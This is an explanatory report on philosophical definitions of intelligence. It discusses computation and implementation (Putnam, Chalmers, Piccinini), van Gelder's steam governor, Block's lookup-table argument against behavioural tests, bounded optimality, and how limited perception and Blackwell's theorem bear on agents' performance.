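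Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument to see how far it can go. He supposes the rock has a clock, meaning a part that reliably passes through a long series of states, and a dial, meaning a part that stays wherever it is put. A rock with both parts implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers takes this to show that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, which has to be able to respond differently if events go differently. Automata with inputs are harder to implement in this trivial way, but a system with a dial and a record of all its inputs can still do it. Chalmers's example is a device that outputs zero whatever number it receives. With those two parts, it would count as implementing a program that tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way.

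Chalmers's solution is to look at the system's parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each state has many components, and the next value of each component depends on the current values of the others. To implement one, a physical system needs a separate region for each component, and the regions have to affect each other as the program specifies. A fake would quickly become enormous, because every region would have to keep a record of all the others. With three components, the fake triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it has grown by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Chalmers admits that this only rules out fakes that could physically exist, and that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory.

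Searle had made a similar claim that his wall could be seen as running the word processor WordStar. *Philosophy of AI* (2025), a survey chapter, quotes his view that the computation is "in the eye of the beholder". The view has some appeal because a row of switches in the pattern 1010110, the chapter's example, can stand for the letter V, the number 86 or a shade of grey, depending on the convention. Searle is right that people choose the convention. But once someone connects the switches to a printer, the pattern makes the printer produce a V, and reinterpreting a wall will not make it do the same.

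Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He argues that over a limited period, every open system implements the trace of a program running on a particular input. Chalmers could accept this, so the disagreement is about whether a trace is enough. That question is hard for consciousness. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has asked how cutting a connection that the brain isn't currently using could change what someone feels. It is much easier to see that a trace is not enough for intelligence, because Bryson defines intelligence as a capacity, which includes what a system would do in contexts that never arise. A film of a grandmaster's winning game shows the right moves, but it would show the same moves if the opponent played differently.

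Putnam argued that any system with the right dependence of outputs on inputs implements every automaton with that dependence. Putnam himself didn't think that inputs and outputs could be relabelled at will. His argument therefore doesn't make rocks intelligent in Bryson's sense, because a rock doesn't turn contexts into suitable actions. But if he was right, the word "computation" in her definition is redundant, because anything that responds suitably automatically runs every program that would respond that way.

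The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini restricts the word "computation" differently. On the mechanistic account in his book *Physical Computation* (2015), a system computes only if it is a mechanism with the function of processing states by a rule that depends on differences between the states, not on their material. An abacus works equally well with wooden or glass beads. A stomach also transforms what goes into it, but digestion depends on the particular chemistry, so it isn't computation. A rock has no such function, so it doesn't compute. On Chalmers's more permissive account, even a rock implements a trivial one-state automaton.

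A strict account of computation is a problem for the claim that all intelligence is computation. In a plant that bends towards light, auxin carries information about where the light is, but it also makes the cells grow. If that is more like a stomach than an abacus, the plant doesn't compute, and Bryson would have to stop calling it intelligent or accept that some intelligence isn't computation. She avoids this problem by using "computation" to mean the physical transformation of information, but that also covers a pair of sunglasses, which transform the information in light. Her claim then rules out little besides minds that need no energy and minds that aren't physical.

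### Brock's alternative

Brock also calls intelligence a subset of computation, but he wants to define the subset by how the computing is done. He argues that an agent's behaviour varies endlessly with its surroundings, while the mechanism that produces it is limited, so describing the mechanism should be easier than listing everything intelligent behaviour might include.

Brock starts from the view that every physical process could be a computation, then counts only those that contribute to the agent's behaviour. This excludes gas clouds in a distant galaxy but includes the springiness of a foot on uneven ground. The restriction is his answer to the charge that the term "computation" is empty. It is looser than Chalmers's because it requires only an effect on what the agent does, not a particular causal structure. Brock also says at one point that the processes must be "deliberately included",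 which makes sense for a robot but not for a frog.

He then proposes three properties that might separate intelligent computation from other computation. One is that it combines several *paradigms*, meaning ways of using physics to compute, such as digital, analog, neural and mechanical. Brock's group built a soft robotic hand that can turn objects over in its fingers with almost no digital computation, because the material adapts to the object's shape.

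Another is that the components interact in varied and active ways. Software engineers usually keep the interactions between parts few and fixed in advance, so that a fault in one part doesn't spread. Brock thinks this makes systems brittle when something unexpected happens. His evidence includes an experiment in which researchers grafted an eye onto a tadpole's tail. The surrounding tissue connected the eye to the nervous system, and the tadpole began to respond to light falling on it, although tadpoles did not evolve to have eyes on their tails.

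The remaining property is that the agent and its environment share the computation. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle turns a piece on the table to see if it fits, which is easier than rotating it in her head. Brock suspects that sharing works best when the agent and environment use the same paradigm, as when a hand and a puzzle piece push against each other.

Brock says his view "cannot be called a definition" because researchers still have to find the right properties, and he allows that they may never find a sharp set. His three properties are hard to apply to ordinary cases. A thermostat's parts interact in one fixed way, so it lacks the interaction Brock requires. But it arguably has the other two properties, since it combines a bending metal strip with an electrical switch and relies on the room's temperature to determine when it stops. A chatbot is also hard to place, because Brock lists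 neural computation as its own paradigm and it isn't clear whether a neural network running on digital chips uses one paradigm or two. Bryson counts both systems as intelligent without having to settle these questions. The spare railway computer falls outside both subsets. On Bryson's view it computes but isn't intelligent, and on Brock's it isn't computing at all as long as it affects nothing.

The bigger difficulty is discovering the right properties. Researchers would have to compare intelligent systems with unintelligent ones, so they would need a way to tell them apart before knowing the properties. In practice they would go by behaviour, as Bryson does. Brock seems to do so too, since he uses "cognition" for the mechanisms and "intelligence" for how they produce behaviour that solves problems. His approach may therefore work better as a later stage of the same inquiry. Chemists also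 identified water by its look and taste before they learned its composition, and then used the composition to correct some of their earlier judgements.

### The steam-engine governor

Some critics deny that intelligence is any kind of computation. The philosopher Tim van Gelder's best-known example is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the eighteenth century. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, so the engine slows down. When it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

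An engineer could do the same job with a computer that measured the speed, compared it with the desired speed, calculated a correction and adjusted the valve. Van Gelder argued that Watt's device does none of these things. It has no separate steps, because the arms, the valve and the engine all influence each other continuously. He also thought that nothing in it represents anything else. The natural way to describe it is with an equation for the angle $\theta$ of the arms:

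$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$

Here $\omega$ is the speed of the engine, $n$ the gearing, $g$ gravity, $l$ the length of the arms and $r$ the friction at the hinge. The terms on the right-hand side are an outward push from the spinning, an inward pull from gravity, and friction, which eventually stops the arms from swinging back and forth. Van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, sums up his position as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems", and offers it as an empirical alternative to the view that they are digital computers.

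He didn't claim that the governor is cognitive. But under Bryson's definition it is intelligent, as a thermostat is, because it responds to a change in speed with a suitable change in the valve. If it doesn't compute, it is a counterexample to her claim that all intelligence is computation.

One reply is that the governor does contain a representation. Tonneau reports the philosopher William Bechtel's answer to van Gelder, that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. The equation gives this some support. When the arms are steady, both the acceleration and the friction term are zero, which leaves

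$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,(n\omega)^2}$

If the governor's arms are 30 centimetres long, they sit at about 48 degrees when the spindle turns at 67 revolutions a minute and at about 66 degrees when it turns at 86. The speed can therefore be worked out from the angle, and the valve in effect uses the angle as a measure of speed. Van Gelder could answer that this holds only when the arms are steady, because the angle lags behind while the speed is changing, which is when the governor is needed. But a slow thermometer still measures temperature, so a lag doesn't seem enough to stop the angle from representing speed. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel adds that dynamical explanations are compatible with the usual kind in cognitive science and may supplement them.

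A better reply is that not all computation is digital. Isaac argues in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation* that critics of computationalism have relied too heavily on intuitions about simple devices like the governor. He recommends thinking instead about analog computers such as the MONIAC, which modelled an economy with flowing water. It worked continuously, like the governor, and people built it to compute.

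Brock goes further and finds it implausible that the same function should count as computation in one physical device but not in another. This overlooks cases like a thrown stone. A computer can calculate the stone's path, but the stone doesn't calculate it by following it. The governor differs from the stone because its arms pick up information about the engine, and Watt put them there so that this information would control the valve. By Piccinini's standard, the governor probably computes, since an electrical sensor could replace the arms without changing the rule. Van Gelder has a good case against the claim that all intelligence is *digital* computation, but Bryson doesn't make that claim.

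### Can an algorithm tell what matters?

A cook is heating milk when the doorbell rings, the neighbour starts drilling, a fly lands on the table and a toddler crawls towards the stove. She immediately goes to the toddler, though nobody gave her a list of everything that might matter in a kitchen and nobody could write a complete one.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that no algorithm can fully replicate how organisms work out what is relevant. It defines an algorithm as a finite set of symbols encoding operations that a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out. An algorithm works in a "small world", where somebody has already specified the possible objects and actions. Organisms live in a "large world" of vague and ambiguous cues, and have to find out what is relevant before they can solve any problem.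 The paper calls this *relevance realization* and attributes it to every living thing, including bacteria.

Their main argument against an algorithmic account is a regress. A program that finds the relevant features of a situation by searching through candidates must first choose which candidates to search. That choice is another problem of relevance, which needs another search, and so on. They say rules of thumb don't help, because an agent has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can pick the right rule. They add that no one could define the class of relevant things in advance, since a doorbell, a toddler and a smell of burning share no property that makes them relevant.

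The regress is a difficulty for a program that searches explicitly for relevance at every level, but a system can pick out what matters without searching for it. A thermostat's metal strip responds only to temperature, so the thermostat doesn't have to rule out the doorbell as irrelevant. A cook finds a child's cry hard to ignore, partly because of evolution and partly because of what she has learned. Jaeger and colleagues would object that people fixed in advance what the thermostat responds to, and that even machine learning works within a frame that people supply. That is true, but evolution also supplied the cook with eyes, ears and many preferences. If an inherited starting point can stop the regress for her, it is hard to see why a built-in one can't do so for a machine.

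Researchers have also begun to turn the theory into software. *Realize What Matters* (2026) uses relevance realization, as described by Jaeger's co-author John Vervaeke and others, to derive computational principles for organising large amounts of text or other material. It treats relevance as something that depends on the task and changes as the system learns more. This doesn't refute Jaeger and colleagues, because they accept that algorithms can imitate relevance realization and deny only that algorithms can capture all of it, and because in a reasoning task someone has usually already supplied the question.

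The stronger part of Jaeger and colleagues' case is about goals. They argue that something can be relevant only to a system for which things can go well or badly. An organism has goals of its own because it has to keep rebuilding itself or die. A cell, for example, makes the enzymes that run the reactions that make more enzymes. The most basic right action for an organism is the one that keeps it alive, while a machine has only the purposes that people give it. They add that an organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities it notices continually reshape one another, so nobody can list them all beforehand.

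Programs handle feedback between parts all the time, so feedback alone doesn't rule out computation. Jaeger and colleagues say that life involves more than feedback because its parts also produce each other, and they warn against confusing a simulation with the thing it simulates. The warning is fair for metabolism, since a simulated stomach doesn't digest any food. But a program that simulates a chess player and picks a move has actually picked a move. If intelligence is the capacity to turn contexts into suitable actions, simulating it closely enough, with the outputs connected to something, looks much more like chess than digestion. To rebut this, Jaeger and colleagues would need to show that in some contexts an organism responds suitably and no algorithm could. The regress doesn't show that. Neither does their appeal to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for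 arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, because an agent can act well without proving every truth.

They may still be right that only living things have goals of their own. That would be a serious objection to McCarthy's definition if "the ability to achieve goals" meant goals that originate in the system. Bryson's definition requires only some standard for the action, which can come from outside the system.

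## Whether two systems that behave alike are equally intelligent

Two machines could do the same job in different ways. Each receives a digit every second and displays the last digit of the running total, so after 7, 8 and 4 it shows 9. One machine stores the digit it is showing and adds each new digit to it. The other stores the answer for every possible sequence of up to 20 digits and looks up the sequence it has received so far. For the first 20 seconds, nobody could tell the machines apart by watching their displays.

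Over those 20 seconds the machines have the same mapping but different procedures, and it isn't clear from Bryson's definition whether they are equally intelligent. "The capacity to do the right thing at the right time" is about what a system can achieve, and both machines achieve the same. "The subset of computation that transforms a context into action" seems to be about the computing itself, which the two machines do very differently. This report refers to these as the mapping reading and the procedure reading.

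In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber says that some people think intelligence is like a bad cold, while others think it is like fluency in Italian. A cold has a hidden cause, so a schoolboy can cough and groan without having one. But if someone has chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say he is faking fluency, because speaking like that is all there is to being fluent.

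John McCarthy seems to have thought, at least early on, that two systems could behave alike without being equally intelligent. In 1956 he and Claude Shannon wrote that a definition of thinking must include "something relating to the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses", because a machine might simply look its responses up.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block turned this worry into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His target was a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. It is roughly Bryson's definition restricted to typed conversation, and it grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The argument goes like this:

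1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a team of programmers could in principle list all the sensible ones.
2. A machine that searched this list could respond sensibly to anything a judge typed.
3. The machine would not be intelligent.
4. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it also matters how a system produces its responses.

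The machine is very simple. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues until the hour is up. Block suggests that the programmers write all the replies as his Aunt Bertha would, to keep the personality consistent. In another version, they store a branching tree with one reply for each thing the judge might say at each point.

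Block claims only that some procedures are too simple to count as intelligent, whatever behaviour they produce. A system can be intelligent, in his view, without working like a human being. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, and whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

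### Could anyone list every conversation?

It is hard to dispute that the list is finite, since a keyboard has a limited number of keys and people type at a limited speed. Block thinks the same holds for behaviour in general. For example, a Martian's eyes might work like a film camera that produces pictures made of black and white dots, and a fixed number of dots can form only a finite number of pictures.

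The obvious objection is that the machine works only if its programmers know in advance how long the conversation will last. Block answers that people have a limit too, because they die, and few could get through a test that lasted ninety years. This isn't entirely satisfying, because a person who dies in mid-conversation is more like an adding machine that someone has unplugged. Left running, the adding machine can carry on past 20 digits, while the table machine has nothing left to look up. Block concedes that people probably do have an unlimited capacity that his machine lacks, if we ignore death, boredom and so on. But he says we can't describe this capacity without a theory of what goes on inside people, and a definition based on behaviour was supposed to make such a theory unnecessary.

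The list would also have to include timing, as the computer scientist Drew McDermott points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). If a judge asks Aunt Bertha for 347 + 702 and then asks her to divide 40,803 by 203, she should take longer over the division. A machine that answered both at the same speed would reveal that it was a machine. So each stored reply needs a schedule for typing each character.

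### How big the table would be

Many people's first objection is that the table could never exist. The digit machine shows how quickly the trouble starts. A table that covers 10 possible percepts over 20 steps needs an entry for every possible history, which makes

$\sum_{t=1}^{20} 10^t = \frac{10^{21} - 10}{9} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{20}$

entries. At one byte each, they would fill about five and a half million 20-terabyte disks, and a 21st step would make the table ten times bigger. The adding machine can do the same job with 100 entries, one for each combination of the digit it is showing and the digit it has just heard.

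The numbers are far larger for conversation. Block's rough estimate for an hour is $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. McDermott limited each message to 500 characters, mostly made up of 10,000 common words, and still estimated $10^{367}$ possible messages for a single turn. By comparison, the observable universe would hold about $2 \times 10^{185}$ cubes one Planck length (about $10^{-35}$ metres) across. McDermott estimates that the whole tree, with about 50 exchanges, has $10^{17,500}$ nodes. Fifty turns at his figure would give $10^{18,350}$, but the difference doesn't change the conclusion.

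Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, turned the question round and asked how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. If a machine can store $N$ bits and the conversation carries $\beta$ bits a second, the limit is

$t = \frac{\log_2 N}{\beta}$

seconds. He took people to speak 200 words a minute at 5 bits a word, or about 17 bits a second. A machine the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck-sized volume, would last 36.6 seconds. In a universe ten times older, it would last only 0.6 seconds longer. But a signal would take billions of years to cross such a machine, so Shieber then allowed only machines small enough to deliver their replies in time, which brought the limit down to about 27 seconds. A ball with a radius of one mile, storing a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, would run out in under six seconds.

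The formula also applies to chatbots. A one-terabyte file holds $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, so a table of conversations that size would cover less than three seconds of talk. If a chatbot fits in such a file and can talk sensibly for an hour, it must use a far more compact method than looking up whole conversations, though it may still have memorised many shorter passages.

Block replies that his argument needs only a machine that is possible in principle. The definition he is attacking says what intelligence *is*, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it, even if nobody could build the machine. He adds that the obstacle to building it is the laws of physics. In a universe where matter was infinitely divisible, the whole list might fit inside a head, and human psychology could be the same as it is here.

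He also suggests that the real machine might not need to be so big. Programmers could restrict the judge to Basic English, which has 850 words, or combine a small tree with some of the tricks that simple chatbots use. McDermott is rightly suspicious of the tricks. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks the machine what his name is. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might have given. A programmer will be tempted to save an enormous amount of space by storing the name once and inserting it whenever the judge asks, but then the machine is remembering something and using it. With enough tricks like this, the machine might manage an hour of conversation, but it would no longer be obviously unintelligent.

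Block's lookup table is possible only in principle, and whether that is enough to refute a definition of intelligence based on behavior depends on what the definition is for. If it is supposed to capture what people mean by "intelligent", a counterexample that is possible in principle is enough. The objection has less force against Bryson, who says she chose her definitions for clarity and doesn't claim that everyone uses them. Someone who has just had a long conversation with an actual machine can disregard the table, since no actual machine could be one. Shieber grants that Block is right in principle, but argues that, on very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, passing the Turing test is strong statistical evidence that a machine isn't relying on a table. He adds that this defeats only Block's objection to the test, and that some other objection might succeed.

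Daniel Dennett proposed changing the definition to exclude the table, by requiring that a system respond sensibly without its resources growing exponentially with the length of the task. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on how the system works inside. He also thinks it may exclude too much. For all anyone knows, human brains also use methods whose demands would eventually grow exponentially, and get by because ordinary problems are short enough.

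This reply counts against judging systems by behaviour alone, but not against the procedure reading of Bryson's definition, which already allows internal computation to matter.

### Would the table be unintelligent?

The premise that the machine isn't intelligent gets much less attention, because nearly everyone accepts it. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the list.

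He compares this to the case of a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Once we know this, we stop giving Jones credit for the moves.

But borrowing can't be the whole explanation. People also get most of their best ideas from others, and we don't call them unintelligent for it. Block says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow from. He thinks it is unintelligent because its processing is too elementary and lacks a certain "richness", which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He admits that he can't say much more about this richness,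 but argues that he doesn't have to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one.

The comparison with paper clips is somewhat weak. We have handled plenty of paper clips, but our feeling that tables are stupid comes from small tables, like phone books and lists of square roots, and may not be reliable for one with $10^{17,500}$ entries. If intelligence is a mapping from context to action, the table would be far more intelligent than a toaster, because it does the right thing in vastly more contexts.

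McDermott goes further and argues that the table might have a mind. His argument doesn't depend on its size. He starts with an ordinary program that simulates Aunt Bertha accurately, and supposes for the sake of argument that it is intelligent. It reads a message, works out a reply, updates what it knows, and repeats. Then he rewrites it in the way that compilers rewrite programs to make them run faster:

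- He adds a separate branch for every message the judge could type.
- Within each branch, the program now knows what the message was, so he works out the reply in advance and replaces all the reasoning with an instruction to print it.
- He does the same for the judge's next message, and the one after that, until the hour runs out.

By the end, only a gigantic list of rules like "if the judge has said this, print that" is left, which is Block's table. McDermott asks at which step the intelligence disappeared, given that the behaviour never changed, and says there is no plausible answer.

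One problem with this is that gradual changes can add up to a real difference. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time eventually goes bald, although nobody can say which lost strand made him bald.

A more specific objection concerns how the table is built. Replacing Aunt Bertha's reasoning with a finished reply requires knowing the reply, and the natural way to get it is to run her program on that message. Doing this for every branch means running her through every possible conversation. If the original program thinks, then a great deal of thinking goes on during construction, and the finished table could be just a record of it. McDermott says that the rewriting is mindless, but his method seems uncomfortably close to one he rules out, in which sentient beings act out all the conversations. He rules it out because the judge would then really be talking to those beings, only with a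 delay.

McDermott's stronger argument is that the tree doesn't show how a machine gets from one point on it to the next. Any program that runs for only an hour passes through a finite number of states, so we could draw a tree of everything it might do, whether the program is brilliant or stupid. The tree describes the mapping, so we have to examine the procedure to find out whether the machine is looking things up.

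Block also imagined a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and another that does so by applying a theory of your psychology. He suggested that arguably neither would be intelligent, though both would behave exactly as you do. Neither seems to need an exponentially large table. But he was much less sure about these cases, and Shieber reports that he later said his claim about the computer with the psychological theory went too far. So the case for considering a system's internal workings when judging its intelligence is strongest for the pure table, which can't exist, and weaker for more realistic machines.

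### The best program for a given machine

Real systems differ in a more practical way, which is that some of them take too long. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian dealt with this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Asking for an agent that always takes the best possible action is hopeless, they argued, because working out the best action takes time and the world carries on in the meantime. They asked instead which *program* is best for a particular machine. The answer is

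$l_{opt} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(\text{Agent}(l, M), E, U)$

Here $M$ is a machine with a certain speed and amount of memory, and $L_M$ is the set of programs $l$ that it can run. $\text{Agent}(l, M)$ is the mapping from percepts to actions produced by running $l$ on $M$. $E$ is the environment, or the range of environments the agent might face. $U$ is the utility function, which scores outcomes, and $V$ is the agent's expected score. "Arg max" means the program that makes $V$ as large as possible, and such a program is called *bounded optimal*.

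Take a kitchen machine that watches a pan of milk through a camera and can turn off the gas. Suppose that $U$ gives 10 points for hot milk, 6 for lukewarm milk and 0 if the milk boils over. In 80% of pans, the milk boils over 8 seconds after it starts to froth. In the other 20%, it takes 20 seconds. The machine can run two programs:

- *Exact* calculates how the heat is moving through the milk and always finds the ideal moment to turn off the gas, but the calculation takes 12 seconds from the first froth.
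- *Rough* turns off the gas when the froth reaches a mark on the side of the pan. It reacts within a second, but in one pan out of ten, steam fools the camera and the milk ends up lukewarm.

Exact is still calculating when most of the pans boil over, so it succeeds only with the slow ones:

$V(\text{Exact}) = 0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2$

$V(\text{Rough}) = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6 = 9.6$

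Rough wins easily on this machine, although Exact would give a better answer given enough time. On a machine twice as fast, Exact finishes in 6 seconds, saves every pan and scores 10, so it is the better program there.

Finding the best program is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker target. A program meets it if, running on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on every sufficiently difficult problem as the best program does on the original machine.

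Although bounded optimality compares programs, it does not favour the procedure reading, because $V$ depends on the program only through $\text{Agent}(l, M)$, which is a mapping. Two programs that always produce the same actions at the same times therefore get the same score. Exact does badly because, while it calculates, the machine's action at every moment is "leave the gas on". The textbook function $f : P^* \to A$ captures this only if we treat each tick of the clock as a new percept that needs an action. A slow program and a fast one then have different mappings, and "the right time" in Bryson's definition covers the difference.

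Bounded optimality doesn't penalise a lookup table either. If the table fits in the machine's memory and the machine can search it quickly, the table can be as good as any other program. Block's table fails because it isn't in $L_M$ for any machine that could exist.

### What this means for "more intelligent"

Block used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, and he set aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. But the two readings of Bryson's definition give different rankings.

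On the mapping reading, two systems that would act alike in every context are equally intelligent, however they work inside. We therefore have to specify which contexts count before we can say that two systems behave alike. If the job never involves more than 20 digits, the adding machine and the table machine are equally intelligent. If it sometimes involves 21, the adding machine is more intelligent, because it does the right thing in contexts where the table machine can't.

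We also have to find out how the two systems would behave in untested contexts, and knowing their procedures helps with this, even if we care only about behaviour. Someone who learns that a system has memorised its answers, like the student with the proof, knows to test it on a changed problem. Sritriratanarak and Garcia want to judge intelligence entirely from outside, but they say that a lookup table can be extremely skilled at a task without any other intelligence. Their position is consistent because they also require learning, knowledge and reasoning, which a tester can check by giving the system something new. If a table somehow passed those tests too, they would have no grounds left for calling it unintelligent.

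On the procedure reading, the adding machine is more intelligent even over the first 20 digits, because it does with 100 entries what the other system does with $10^{20}$. A compact procedure can't store every answer, so it has to use some pattern in the task, and if that pattern continues, the procedure will probably work in new contexts too. But if the rules change after the 20th digit, the adding machine will give wrong answers.

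Under the procedure reading, a system's intelligence also depends on how much time, memory and energy it uses to compute, and a system that uses little of one may use a lot of another. A table can take up a lot of memory but answer very quickly, while a short program can take hours. To rank them on a single scale, we have to decide how to weigh time against memory. Some researchers would also count how much experience a system needed to learn its mapping.

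Suppose two students finish an exam at the same moment with identical answers, but one worked as hard as possible and the other spent half the time looking out of the window. Many people would call the second student more intelligent. They probably also expect her to do better on a harder exam, and if they learned that she wouldn't, it isn't clear that they would still call her more intelligent. Their judgment therefore may not support counting effort as part of intelligence.

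## How limited perception shapes the mapping

Two systems can behave alike even though one of them notices much more than the other. Ann and Beth gather mushrooms in the same wood, and both eat the brown ones and leave the red ones. Ann can tell mushrooms apart only by colour. Beth can also see which ones are poisonous, but she eats whatever is brown out of habit. Ann already does as well as anyone could who sees only colour, while Beth could do better just by changing her habit.

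### What an agent can tell apart

The world can influence an agent's actions only through what the agent perceives. An *observation function*, $O(x \mid w)$, gives the probability that the agent gets percept $x$ when the world is in state $w$. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid x)$, then gives the probability that it takes action $a$ after getting percept $x$, so the agent has to treat two world states alike if they always produce the same percept.

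Let $p(w)$ be the probability of state $w$, and $U(w,a)$ the score for taking action $a$ in it. The expected score of a policy is

$V(\pi, O) = \sum_{w,x,a} p(w)\,O(x \mid w)\,\pi(a \mid x)\,U(w,a)$

and the best score that any policy could get with that perception is

$V^*(O) = \sum_x \max_a \sum_w p(w)\,O(x \mid w)\,U(w,a)$

The best action for each percept is the one that does best on average across all the states that might have produced that percept.

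Suppose the wood contains mushrooms in these proportions:

| | Edible | Poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose 40% of mushrooms are brown and edible, 10% are brown and poisonous, 10% are red and edible, and 40% are red and poisonous. Eating an edible mushroom earns 1 point, eating a poisonous one loses 2, and leaving a mushroom scores 0. Someone who can see everything eats only the edible half and averages 0.5 points per mushroom. Someone who sees only colour should eat the brown ones, which adds $0.4 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ to the average, and leave the red ones, which would add $0.1 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.7$, so the best average using colour alone is 0.2. Someone who can't tell any mushroom from any other should leave them all and score 0, because eating them all would average −0.5.

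Ann and Beth both score 0.2, which is 0.3 below what full perception allows. Ann falls short entirely because of what she can't see, while Beth sees enough to score 0.5 but uses it poorly. Nobody could tell this by watching them eat. But if someone announced the points after every mushroom, Beth could learn to score 0.5, while Ann would stay at 0.2 no matter how much feedback she got.

This makes "the right thing at the right time" ambiguous. Ann eats the brown poisonous mushrooms and leaves the red edible ones, so she is wrong about one mushroom in five if we judge her by the state of the world, but never wrong if we judge her by her context. The part of Bryson's definition about transforming a context into action suggests judging her by her context. But Bryson also says intelligence requires perceiving contexts, and Ann is worse at that than Beth. It seems best to keep both numbers, since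 $V^*(O)$ measures how good an agent's perception is for a task and $V^*(O) - V(\pi, O)$ measures how much of that perception the agent fails to use.

The value of perception also depends on the stakes. If eating a poisonous mushroom lost Ann 5 points instead of 2, eating the brown ones would average −0.1 points, so she should leave every mushroom, and her eyesight, though unchanged, would not improve her score.

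### When two states look alike

Flipping a coin wouldn't help Ann, because in a single decision a random mixture of two actions scores somewhere between them and can't beat the better one. Memory wouldn't help her either if each mushroom is unrelated to the one before.

The effect of limited perception changes when an agent's action determines which state it meets next. Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan gave a small example in 1994 that can be retold as a story about a robot carrying parcels between two rooms that look identical to it. To cross between them, the robot has to go right from the left room and left from the right room. It earns a point for each crossing and loses a point each time it bumps into a wall.

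If the robot has no memory and always makes the same move, such as going right, it crosses at most once and then bumps into the wall forever. Over 100 moves it scores −98 or −100. If it flips a coin before each move, it crosses about half the time and averages 0. Chance helps here because it frees the robot when a fixed rule would keep it stuck. Memory helps much more. A robot that remembers its last move and always makes the opposite one bumps into the wall at most once, at the start, and scores 98 or 100. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed that both gaps can be arbitrarily large, because there is no limit on the points at stake.

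Memory lets the robot distinguish situations that look the same, without a better camera. When it remembers which way it last went, the context "looks like a room" becomes two, "looks like a room, last went right" and "looks like a room, last went left", which call for opposite actions.

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* faces a similar problem. It swims in fairly straight *runs*, and every second or so it *tumbles*, which points it in a new random direction. It should keep going when it swims towards food and tumble when it swims away, but the concentration of food at a given spot is the same in both cases. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, explains that the cell is too small to compare its two ends reliably before random jostling turns it round. Instead, it compares the current concentration with its memory of the concentration a little earlier in the run. If the concentration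 is rising, it runs for longer. It still can't tell which direction would be best, so it leaves the new direction to chance.

### Why many senses cannot be ranked

If at dusk Ann mistook brown for red, or red for brown, one time in ten, her best score would drop from 0.2 to 0.11. Her daytime eyesight seems better, for mushrooms and for everything else. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out exactly when such a claim is true.

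Suppose $O$ is one source of information and $O'$ is another. Blackwell's theorem is that $O$ is at least as good as $O'$ for *every* decision, whatever the probabilities and whatever the scores, if and only if there is some way of adding noise to $O$ that produces $O'$:

$O'(y \mid w) = \sum_x G(y \mid x)\,O(x \mid w)$

Here $G$ gives the probability that the noise turns percept $x$ into percept $y$. $G$ can't depend on the world state, because whoever adds the noise sees only $x$.

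One direction is easy to prove. If noise can turn $O$ into $O'$, an agent with $O$ can add that noise itself and copy what an agent with $O'$ would do, so it can always do at least as well. By day, Ann could match her performance at dusk by deliberately mixing up one colour in ten. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if no noise can turn $O$ into $O'$, then $O'$ is the better source for at least one decision.

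Suppose a third forager, Clara, is colour-blind but has a good sense of smell, and 60% of the poisonous mushrooms stink while none of the edible ones do. Her best policy is to eat everything that doesn't stink. With the original scores she gets $0.5 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.1$, so Ann's colour vision is more useful. But if eating a poisonous mushroom causes only a mild stomach ache and deducts only half a point, Clara gets 0.4 and Ann gets 0.35.

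Neither colour nor smell is a noisy version of the other. A stink shows for certain that a mushroom is poisonous, and adding noise to colour can't produce that certainty. A brown mushroom is 80% likely to be edible, while one that doesn't stink is only 71% likely to be, and adding noise to smell can't raise that figure. Which sense is better therefore depends on what the forager stands to gain and lose.

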